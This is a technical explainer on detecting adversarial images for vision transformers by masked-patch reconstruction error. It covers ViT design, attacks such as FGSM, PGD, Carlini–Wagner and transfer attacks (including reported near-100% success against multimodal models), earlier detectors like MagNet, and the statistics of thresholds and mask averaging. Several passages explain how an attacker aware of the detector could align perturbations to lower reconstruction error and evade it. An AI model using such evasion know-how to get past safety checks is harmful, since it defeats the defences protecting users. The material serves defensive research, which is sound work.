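# Detecting adversarial images for vision transformers by masked-patch reconstruction

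## Vision transformers, adversarial images and masked autoencoders

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. A defender can retrain the classifier to withstand such images, or leave it unchanged and screen its inputs. Some screening methods hide parts of each input image and use a second model, trained only on unaltered images, to reconstruct them. They flag the image if the reconstruction differs too much from what was hidden, or if the classifier's output changes when it is given the reconstructed image. The protected classifier, called the target classifier, can have any design, but the approach fits most naturally with vision transformers, which already divide an image into patches that can be hidden.

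### From pixels to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). The ViT uses the transformer, an architecture for sequences of words, with as few changes as possible, and replaces the words with small square patches of the image.

A vision transformer cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 square patches, 196 in all, each 16 pixels wide. In general, an image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P, so 32-pixel patches would yield 49. Each 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, the embedding, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts a CLS token (short for "classification") at the front of the sequence. This is a vector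 that contains no pixel data and starts out the same for every image. The main body of the network therefore receives 197 vectors.

There they pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the common ViT-Base size. The central operation in each layer is attention. The layer computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values,

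$$\sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights for each token positive and sum to one. A large $A_{ij}$ means that token $j$ contributes heavily to the new state of token $i$. ViT-Base runs 12 such computations side by side in every layer, and a small network then processes each token on its own. After the last layer a classification head reads the final state of the CLS token and outputs one score per class. The highest score decides the label.

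Two features of this design matter for attacks and their detection. First, attention is global from the first layer, so a change in one corner of the picture can affect the CLS token immediately, whereas a layer of a convolutional network (the older standard design) mixes only neighbouring pixels. Second, the CLS token is optional, and some models omit it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the image-patch vectors worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

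Much of the current use of vision transformers is inside models that take both images and text. Most of these models use an image encoder pretrained for another purpose, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Kimi K3 instead trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model. A few recent models, including one from the Gemma team, have no separate encoder and feed image patches to the language model through a single linear map. In a controlled comparison by Brown and colleagues, this design lowered accuracy on questions about images. The encoder in Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the model averages the patches' vectors down to 256 for the language model, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model therefore receives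 a grid of vectors for regions of the image, with no single CLS token summarizing the whole image.

### Small changes and wrong labels

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let the classifier label an image $x$ correctly as class $c$. An image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier gives it any label other than $c$ while the distance between $x$ and $z$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$, and all pixel values remain valid. Everything then depends on the distance. The two common choices, on a scale where 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest, are

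$$\|z-x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i-x_i)^2}.$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the Euclidean distance over all values. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to eight levels.

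The L2 and L-infinity limits allow different changes. An attacker who moves all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image by the full 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12.2. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white produces L2 and L-infinity distances of only 1, but that is about thirty times the L-infinity limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither distance faithfully measures what people notice. Both limits describe small changes spread over all or most pixels, which may be called whole-image perturbations. Attackers can instead alter one small region by any amount, which makes an adversarial patch (unrelated to the transformer's image patches).

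*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change as small as eight levels out of 255 can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The shift in the sum therefore grows with $n$, even though the limit on each value stays fixed. For the 224-pixel image and a limit of 8/255, the sum moves by roughly 4,700 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength barely moves the sum, because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply, and the attack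 they derived from it works.

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the classifier's loss (its training error on the correct label) changes with each pixel value, and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$z = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, c)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) instead searches for the smallest change, usually measured in L2, that produces a wrong label. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one looks for minimal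 changes, and one needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because evaluations kept overstating how robust defences were. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference exceeded ten percentage points. PGD with a badly chosen step size can fail against a weak defence and make it look strong, so the strength of the attack is worth checking whenever a defence scores well.

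FGSM, PGD and CW all require the classifier's weights. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a substitute model and then giving the resulting image to the target classifier. This often succeeds because models with different designs and training data tend to fail on the same adversarial images.

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) measured how attacks affect two ViT-Base classifiers before proposing a detector for vision transformers. The classifiers, ViT-16 and ViT-32, are named after the side length of their image patches. The attacks used images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, enlarged to 224 pixels. The L-infinity limit was 0.03, slightly under 8/255. CW has no such limit, and its changes to the ViT-16 images had an L2 norm of 1.37. The three transfer attacks at the bottom of the table used either a ResNet,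 which is a convolutional network, or DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, as the substitute model.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Computed on | Accuracy of ViT-16 | Accuracy of ViT-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.40% | 96.30% |
| FGSM | target classifier | 46.71% | 40.00% |
| PGD | target classifier | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| APGD | target classifier | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| CW | target classifier | 0.16% | 0.08% |
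| SGM | ResNet | 34.10% | 43.50% |
| SE | DeiT-Tiny | 63.07% | 87.99% |
| TR | DeiT-Tiny | 42.46% | 82.55% |

PGD reduces the accuracy of ViT-16 from 95.40% to 0.05%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. FGSM, which takes a single step, leaves nearly half the labels correct, so catching FGSM images shows only that a detector works against a mild attack. Transfer attacks vary most in their effect. Those computed on DeiT-Tiny reduce the accuracy of ViT-16 far more than that of ViT-32, perhaps because DeiT-Tiny and ViT-16 both divide images into 16×16-pixel patches.

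Models that take images and text are no safer. Their builders often reuse public encoders, and sometimes leave them unchanged. For example, in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues trained 210 such models from 70 encoders and three language models and kept every encoder frozen. An attacker can use a public encoder as a substitute for the target model. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reviews a line of transfer attacks that began this way, and cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues with success rates near 100% against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

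### Masked autoencoders

The reconstruction model is usually a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer trained to predict hidden image patches from the visible ones. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the MAE as an efficient way to train encoders on unlabeled images, not as a defense against attacks.

A training step on the 224-pixel image begins by removing 147 of its 196 patches, chosen uniformly at random. The encoder, an ordinary vision transformer, processes only the embeddings of the remaining 49, with their position vectors added. A mask token then fills each of the 147 empty places. All mask tokens are copies of one learned vector, so only their added position vectors distinguish them. A smaller transformer, the decoder, takes all 196 tokens, uses attention to pass information from the encoded tokens to the mask tokens, and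 outputs 768 pixel values for every patch.

Training then compares the output with the original, on the hidden image patches only. With $M$ the set of hidden image patches, $x_i$ the true pixel values of image patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones, the quantity to minimise is

$$E = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\,\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 .$$

Training minimizes this number, called the reconstruction error, and a detector can later compute it for any new image. The training loss excludes the visible patches, so the decoder reproduces them poorly. Sun and colleagues therefore keep the original pixels of the visible patches and use the decoder's predictions only for the masked ones.

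Masked autoencoders hide 75% of image patches, a share called the masking ratio. BERT, a language model trained on the same principle, hides about 15% of its words. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in images. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are so similar that a model can fill a small hole by extending lines and textures from its edge, but when three quarters of the picture is hidden, it has to rely on larger structure. They tested this by freezing the trained encoder and fitting a linear classifier to its output. Accuracy on ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) ranged from 54.6% at the worst masking ratio to 73.5% at the best. The layout of the mask also affects accuracy. With 75% of patches hidden, accuracy was 63.9% when the mask covered large blocks and 66.0% when it followed a regular grid.

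These figures measure how useful the encoder is for recognition, but a detector needs accurately reconstructed pixels. A detector that compares images also has to keep the decoder, which He and colleagues discard after training. The best masking ratio may differ too, and Sun and colleagues hide only half of the image by default.

He et al. also tried a variant in which they subtract each image patch's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing it with the reconstruction. The decoder then predicts the pattern within the patch rather than its overall brightness or contrast. Recognition accuracy after further training with labels improved slightly, from 84.9% to 85.4%. In a detector, this variant gives much more weight to small differences in a nearly flat patch, such as clear sky, because the standard deviation there is small. Reconstruction errors from the two variants are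 on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly.

Neither variant restores the original exactly. He and colleagues show plausible reconstructions that differ from the original, which is unavoidable when the visible quarter of a picture fits many completions. The clean residual is the difference between an unattacked image and its reconstruction, and any trace of an attack must be distinguishable from it to be detected.

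### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector assigns each image a number, called its score, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is chosen so that attacked images tend to get higher values; the reconstruction error is one candidate.

Suppose five clean images score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30, and four attacked images score 0.16, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. With the threshold at 0.20, the detector flags three of the four attacked images, so the true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacked images that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five clean images, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.32 removes the false alarm but lowers the TPR to 50%.

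The AUC describes the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attacked and a clean image, and the attacked image has the higher score in 17 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.85. (The name stands for "area under the curve", the curve being TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold moves.)

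A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attacked image at a low FPR. If 5% of clean images, say those with unusually busy textures, score above every attacked image, and every attacked image scores above the other 95%, the AUC is 0.95. But a threshold that holds the FPR to 1% lies above all the attacked images, so the detector catches none of them. Sun and colleagues write that a higher AUC corresponds to a higher TPR at a fixed FPR, which is often true in practice but does not follow from the definition. They also set thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 5%, and those results are more informative about actual use.

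Low false positive rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, 100,000 images contain 100 attacks. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 95 of the attacks along with 999 clean images, so more than 90% of its alarms are false.

Choosing the threshold requires only clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls*, whose detector monitors the internal activations of a vision-language model, uses a typical method. It scores held-out clean images, chooses an acceptable FPR (2% in this case), and sets the threshold so that this share of the scores lies above it. The experiment used 100 held-out images, so only two scores lay above the threshold, and the true FPR on new clean images could easily be 1% or 5%.

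Sun and colleagues compute the TPR only on successful attacks, where the classifier labelled the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they do no harm, but including them can change the TPR.

Detecting an attack is a different task from classifying the image correctly despite it. The usual measure for the second task is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack within the limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD images generated afresh throughout training, and it kept 46% accuracy under PGD. A detector's TPR of 99% is not comparable with that figure, because the detector withholds the image instead of recovering its label. Somebody still has to decide what to do without an answer, which is easy for a photo-sorting service and hard for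 a moving car. However, the detector requires no retraining of the target classifier and does not reduce its accuracy on the clean images it lets through.

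## Why a perturbed image should be harder to reconstruct

The argument for using reconstruction error as a score is that a model trained only on clean images learns their regularities, such as how edges continue and textures repeat. An attack adds a pattern that breaks those regularities, so the model should reconstruct the attacked image less accurately. This assumes that attacked images lie outside the distribution of clean images, and that a model trained on that distribution cannot reproduce what lies outside it. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and the methods that followed the earliest detectors are largely attempts to depend less on one or the other.

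### MagNet and the manifold of clean images

A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. Pictures of handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, so they plausibly lie on or near a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions, called a manifold. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) starts from this common hypothesis. An attacker who adjusts pixels to fool a classifier has no reason to stay on the manifold.

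Nobody has a formula for the manifold, so nobody can measure an image's distance from it directly. Meng and Chen estimate the distance with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an image into a hidden representation and whose decoder turns that representation back into an image. They train it on clean images to output its own input, and then score a new image $x$ by

$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p .$$

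Reconstruction should leave a clean image almost unchanged but move an off-manifold image closer to the manifold, which leaves a larger difference between input and output. The choice of $p$ in the $p$-norm that measures this difference matters a little, because a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest pixel differences. Meng and Chen used both $p=1$ and $p=2$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

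MagNet's second component, the reformer, replaces the original image with the autoencoder's output before classification. Meng and Chen varied the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which controls how strongly the classifier must favor the wrong label and so how much the image has to change. At high confidence the detector caught most attacks, and at low confidence the reformer restored the correct label for most of them. This matches the manifold argument's prediction that images farther from the manifold should have larger reconstruction errors. The score is therefore weakest on the subtlest attacks. Meng and Chen acknowledge this and add a detector that compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction.

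The MagNet paper explicitly assumes that a function measuring distance to the manifold exists, and it allows that its good results may only show that the attacks of the time were weak. Attackers who knew of MagNet later defeated it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that, even without that knowledge, an attack that keeps the L1 distance (the sum of all absolute changes) small got past MagNet more often than attacks that limit L2.

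### Whether attacked images leave the clean distribution

MagNet defines an image as adversarial only if the classifier is wrong about it and the image has a negligible probability of occurring naturally. Meng and Chen reasonably want to exclude ordinary test errors, but their definition cannot show that the images attacks actually produce lie far enough from clean ones for a model to tell the difference.

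Some indirect support comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated how many dimensions the natural images of a class occupy, and compared this with the set of all images that a classifier assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

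where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th principal direction. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the ratio was about 10 for natural images and about 3,060 for the classifier's confident region. The other measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the classifier.

If the natural images around a photograph formed a flat sheet with 20 dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction would have on average only 20/3,072 (0.65%) of its squared length inside the sheet, and the rest would point away from the clean images. The classifier assigns confident labels to images in almost every direction, so an attacker can find many wrong labels nearby.

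This picture does not establish that a detector would work in practice. Attacks do not choose directions at random. Salvatore and colleagues also sampled the confident region by starting from random noise, so they did not measure perturbed photographs. And a low participation ratio does not rule out variation in the other directions. If 10 directions have variance 1 and 3,062 have variance 0.001, the ratio is about 17, although the images vary in all 3,072. Natural images contain faint detail of this kind. A perturbation of a few brightness levels may be no larger than this detail, so it can point away from the manifold and still leave the image very close to it.

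A more basic objection is that some adversarial images may be ordinary. A classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels one clean image in twenty, so it gets some typical images wrong without any attack, and an attacker might reach one of these by making a small change to another image. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) cite two papers from 2018 for the argument that adversarial images can lie inside the data distribution, and conclude that an estimate of that distribution may not be enough to detect them.

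### Reconstructing from the predicted class

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) introduced a method that uses the predicted label in the reconstruction. An attacked picture of a 6 may still look like a typical 6, but if the classifier calls it a 1, a reconstruction based on that label should match it poorly. They pointed out that the method does not require attacked images to lie off the manifold.

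The detector built by Frosst and colleagues uses a capsule network, a classifier whose units work in groups called capsules. The top of the network has one capsule per class, and each outputs a vector that indicates whether the class is present and describes the particular instance, for example how a digit is slanted. A small second network turns these vectors back into an image, but first the detector sets the vectors of all classes except the predicted one to zero. The reconstruction can therefore draw only on a description of the image as a member of the predicted class. The score is the L2 distance between input and reconstruction, and the threshold allows a false positive rate of 5%. When the researchers altered a 6 and a 9 so that the network read them as 1, the reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the inputs did.

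Qin and colleagues tested how much the class information contributes by building two ordinary convolutional networks of the same size. One reconstructed the image from its entire last hidden layer, and the other used only the part of that layer belonging to the predicted class. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, 63% of images fooled the first network and escaped detection, compared with 28% for the second and 19% for the capsule network.

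The method has trouble with complex images. A photograph contains a background and often several objects, and Qin and colleagues call it misguided to reconstruct all of that from the description of one class. They also doubt that L2 distance reflects visual similarity in such images. A high reconstruction error can have causes other than an attack. On digits overlaid with artificial fog, the capsule network mislabelled 84% of the images, and the detector flagged all of those. This is useful to an operator, but the score measures how badly an image fits its label, whatever the cause.

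### When the autoencoder copies the attack

The other claim in the argument is that a model cannot reproduce what lies outside its training distribution. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, notes in its account of MagNet that an input with a low reconstruction error is not necessarily close to the clean manifold. For example, a network that copies its input exactly has zero error on every clean image, which is what the training objective rewards, but it also has zero error on every attacked image.

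The autoencoder therefore needs a constraint that stops it from copying its input. A narrow hidden layer can do this by forcing the network to discard information. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has no narrow layer, since its hidden layers hold three values per pixel, as many as the colour image itself. Meng and Chen instead added random noise to the training images so that the network learned to remove it. This helps to the extent that attacks resemble random noise. Autoencoders with weak constraints can reproduce anomalies well.

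*Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over hidden representations. A training penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, which limits how much detail reaches the decoder. One of the paper's models reconstructs pixels. Two others work on the image's Fourier transform, which expresses the image as a sum of waves. One reconstructs the amplitudes (how strong each wave is) and the other the phases (where its crests fall). To score the amplitudes, the system combines their reconstruction with the original phases, converts the result back into an image and compares it with the input.

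Gao and colleagues compare the original and the reconstruction differently from MagNet. They pass both images through a convolutional network, take the difference between the activations of a chosen layer, and give that difference to a small classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. The detector therefore needs examples of attacks for training, and its results are weak evidence of how well a threshold on pixel error would work.

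The frequency versions did modestly better than the pixel version. With activations from the target classifier, their average AUC was half a percentage point higher on CIFAR-10 and about two points higher on CIFAR-100.

When the variational autoencoder reconstructed clean images, the classifier's label stayed the same in 80% of cases. For attacked images, the label should change if reconstruction removes the attack. It stayed the same in only 36% of cases with perturbations of up to 2/255, but in 61% with perturbations of up to 8/255. In those cases, enough of the stronger perturbation remained after reconstruction to keep the classifier on the wrong label. A large perturbation can therefore be easy to measure in an image but hard to remove by reconstruction.

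*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reconstructs a classifier's features instead of pixels. Its detector uses 80 small networks to reconstruct the features of all earlier layers in a 12-layer ViT-Base classifier from the output of the last layer. The score then depends on whether the features of different layers are related as they are for clean images.

### What hiding patches adds

A masked autoencoder cannot copy the patches it reconstructs, because it never receives them as input. Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023) built their detector DRAM on this property in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*. They train a masked autoencoder on about a million clean ImageNet photographs and score a new image by its reconstruction error on the masked patches. They use the pixels in those patches only to compute this error, so the model cannot pass a perturbation in them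 through to its output, however large its hidden layers are.

Tsai and colleagues also explain that they prefer reconstruction to other tasks that need no labels because filling in missing patches requires much more of an image's detail, which is where small perturbations are. A network that learns to tell whether an image has been rotated, for instance, can ignore most of the picture.

The visible patches still carry part of the perturbation into the model. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of this in order to clean attacked images rather than detect them. In one example, an attacked image looks almost identical to the original, but a masked autoencoder reconstructs it visibly worse. Another example traces which visible patches contribute most to the reconstruction of one hidden patch. In the clean image, these patches resemble the hidden one. After the attack,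 the decoder's attention weights shift towards distant and dissimilar patches. Each example uses a single image, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

Dou and colleagues support it with a theorem. Write $L$ for the mean reconstruction error on clean images, $L_{adv}$ for the error on attacked ones, $K$ for a term proportional to the average squared change in the decoder's attention weights, and $c$ for a constant that reflects the model's own inaccuracy. Their bound is then

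$$L_{adv} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}(K - c).$$

They take this to show that changes in attention raise the error, but the bound guarantees an error above the clean one only when $K$ exceeds $L + c$. If the attack leaves attention unchanged, the right-hand side is $(L-c)/2$, which is at most half the clean error for any non-negative $c$. An attacked image could therefore have a lower error than a clean one without contradicting the theorem.

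### How the error changes

A direct calculation shows when the error rises and when it falls. The derivation is original and does not come from any of the papers cited. Let $x_M$ be the values in the hidden image patches, $x_V$ those in the visible ones, and $h(x_V)$ the model's prediction of the hidden values. The clean residual is $r = x_M - h(x_V)$. An attack adds $d_M$ to the hidden patches and $d_V$ to the visible ones. If $d_V$ is small, the prediction moves by approximately $J d_V$, where each entry of the matrix $J$ gives the change in one predicted value per unit change in one visible value. The new residual is

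$$r' = (x_M + d_M) - h(x_V + d_V) \approx r + d_M - J d_V .$$

The detector squares this and averages it over the $N$ hidden values. Compared with the clean image, the error changes by

$$\Delta E \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big[\|d_M\|^2 + \|J d_V\|^2 - 2\,d_M\!\cdot\! J d_V + 2\,r\!\cdot\! d_M - 2\,r\!\cdot\! J d_V\Big].$$

The term $\|d_M\|^2$ comes from the perturbation on the hidden patches and can only raise the error, though by a small amount. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, it adds at most $(8/255)^2$, or about 0.001, per value. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations on ViT-16 have an L2 norm of 1.37, so they would add about 0.00001 per value if spread evenly, roughly eighty times less.

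The term $\|J d_V\|^2$ also raises the error, and the limits on the attack don't cap it directly. It measures how much the perturbation on the visible patches changes the prediction. If attention shifts as in the examples of Dou and colleagues, this term could be much larger than the contribution from the hidden patches. It could also be close to zero if the model averages over many patches and the perturbation cancels out.

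The product $d_M \cdot J d_V$ enters with a minus sign, so it lowers the error when the prediction moves in the same direction as the hidden perturbation. Suppose an attacker brightens the entire image by five levels. The model receives brighter visible patches and predicts brighter hidden ones, so $J d_V$ nearly equals $d_M$ and the perturbation almost vanishes from the residual. Masking prevents the model from copying the hidden patches, but it can still infer a hidden change if the visible patches reveal the pattern. The argument for masking is therefore strongest for perturbations that vary irregularly from patch to patch.

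The two terms that contain $r$ can have either sign. If the perturbation flattens a texture that the model had failed to predict, the hidden patch moves closer to the prediction and $r \cdot d_M$ is negative. A change in the visible patches can also improve the prediction by chance. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no particular reason to seek these effects, so the two terms should often average out, but an attacker who does know about it can aim for them.

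The same calculation applies to an ordinary autoencoder. Its input includes every pixel it has to reproduce, so the perturbation $d$ affects both the reconstruction and the image it is compared with. The new residual is $r + (I - J)d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the network copies its input perfectly, $J = I$ and the perturbation cancels out of the residual, whatever its pattern.

The approximation assumes that the prediction responds almost linearly to the perturbation, which is plausible for faint changes spread over the image. It is unreliable for an adversarial patch, which can change pixel values completely, or for a small perturbation that shifts attention from one set of patches to another.

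### One pixel, then a whole image

A single hidden pixel with a clean residual of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale has a squared error of 0.0100. Let $n = d_M - J d_V$ be the net change in the residual, and suppose its size is 0.02.

| Net change $n$ | New residual | Squared error | Difference from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | +0.0044 |
| −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | −0.0036 |
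| Average of both | – | 0.0104 | +0.0004 |

An attack can therefore lower the reconstruction error. The error at a single pixel falls whenever the net change $n$ has the opposite sign to the clean residual and is less than twice the residual's size. If the two signs are equally likely to match or differ, the error rises on average by $n^2$, or 0.0004, which is only 4% of the clean error.

That rise is easier to see in smooth regions than in foliage because smooth regions have smaller clean residuals. In a patch of clear sky, the model might be off by only 0.01, giving a clean squared error of 0.0001. A net change of 0.02 makes the squared error 0.0009 or 0.0001, depending on its sign. The average rise is again 0.0004, but here it is four times the clean error.

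With many pixels, the sign of any one perturbation matters less. A masked autoencoder that hides 147 of 196 patches must reconstruct 112,896 values. If their signs were independent, the favourable and unfavourable cases would nearly cancel, and the error of the whole image would rise by almost exactly 0.0004. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real variation is larger, though still much smaller than for one pixel. An attacker who could make every sign oppose the residual would instead lower the error by 0.0036, nine times the increase from an unaligned attack.

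Even if a perturbation reliably raises an image's reconstruction error, the detector has no unattacked version of the image to compare against. It can only compare the error with those of clean images, some of which are much harder to reconstruct than others. Detection therefore depends on how large the rise is relative to the spread of errors among clean images.

Suppose the reconstruction errors of clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.003, and an attack raises every image's error by 0.0004. The AUC is then about 0.54, barely better than chance, even though every attacked image has a higher error than its clean original. If the standard deviation were 0.0001, the same shift would give an AUC above 0.99.

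## From reconstruction error to an alarm

The basic procedure for turning reconstruction errors into alarms has seven steps.

1. Train a masked autoencoder on clean images and freeze its weights.
2. For an incoming image, choose at random which image patches to hide.
3. Have the model predict the hidden image patches from the visible ones.
4. Compute the reconstruction error over the hidden image patches.
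5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new masks, $K$ masks in all.
6. Combine the $K$ errors into one score, usually their mean.
7. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold for a chosen FPR, the operator runs steps 2 to 6 on held-out clean images. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, the true FPR is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of the target. Training images are a poor reference because a model usually reconstructs them a little better than new ones, which would make the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms. Calibration also has to use the same masking ratio and number of masks as the deployed detector. For example, calibrating with one mask per image and then running the detector with sixteen makes the threshold too high, because scores from a single mask vary more.

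### What averaging over masks does

One mask may happen to hide the foliage in a photograph and leave the sky visible, and the next may do the opposite. The same image therefore gets a different error each time. Let $\sigma_{\text{mask}}$ be the standard deviation of this noise, and $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ the standard deviation between clean images once the noise has averaged out. If the masks are independent, the variance of the mean score over clean images is

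$$\mathrm{Var}(S_K) = \sigma_{\text{img}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{mask}}^2}{K}.$$

Using more masks shrinks only the second term. Suppose an attack raises every image's error by 0.0008, errors on clean images vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{img}} = 0.0003$, mask noise has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{mask}} = 0.0006$, and scores are normally distributed.

| Masks per image | Standard deviation of the score | AUC |
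|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00067 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.00042 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.00034 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.00030 | 0.97 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few masks, and each further mask requires another pass through the model. If the standard deviation between clean images were 0.003 instead, the AUC would stay below 0.58 with any number of masks.

Using more masks also tests more of the image. A mask that hides 75% of 196 patches leaves 49 visible, and a change confined to those 49 affects the error only by changing the predictions for the hidden patches. After four random masks at this ratio, fewer than one patch on average has never been hidden. If each mask hides half the image, about 12 patches remain untested after four masks. Pairing each mask with its complement avoids this, because every patch is hidden in one of the two passes.

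Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, take averaging further. Their detector, MaskDiff-AD, works on tables and text rather than images, but it follows the same steps and trains only on normal records. It hides each entry of a record with a fixed probability, and uses nine probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. For tables it draws 16 masks at each level, or 144 in all. The score for one mask is

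$$s = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \log p(x_j \mid \text{visible entries}),$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden entries and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the value actually there. The final score is the mean over all masks and levels. On a dataset of vehicle insurance claims, detection from a single level first improved and then worsened as the level rose. With few entries hidden, the mask seldom exposes a broken relationship between entries, and with many hidden the model has too little to go on even for normal records. The best level differed between datasets, so Zhang and colleagues average over all nine instead of choosing one. Across 14 tabular datasets, MaskDiff-AD had the best average rank among 14 methods, at 3.9. It did less well on longer texts such as news articles.

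The logarithm makes this score different from a squared error. If an image model predicted a normal distribution for each pixel, with mean $\hat{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score would be $(x-\hat{x})^2/2\sigma^2 + \log\sigma$ plus a constant. An error of 0.02 would then count heavily in clear sky, where $\sigma$ would be small, and lightly in foliage, where it would be large. A standard masked autoencoder outputs one value per pixel and no $\sigma$, so an error of 0.02 adds the same amount to its reconstruction error in either region.

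Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem on false alarms. For $L$ levels, $K$ masks per level, a threshold $\gamma$ above the mean normal score $\mu_0$, a model error $\varepsilon$ and a cap $C$ on the surprise of any entry, it bounds the false positive rate by

$$3\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(L,K)\,(\gamma-\mu_0-\varepsilon)^2}{18\,C^2}\right).$$

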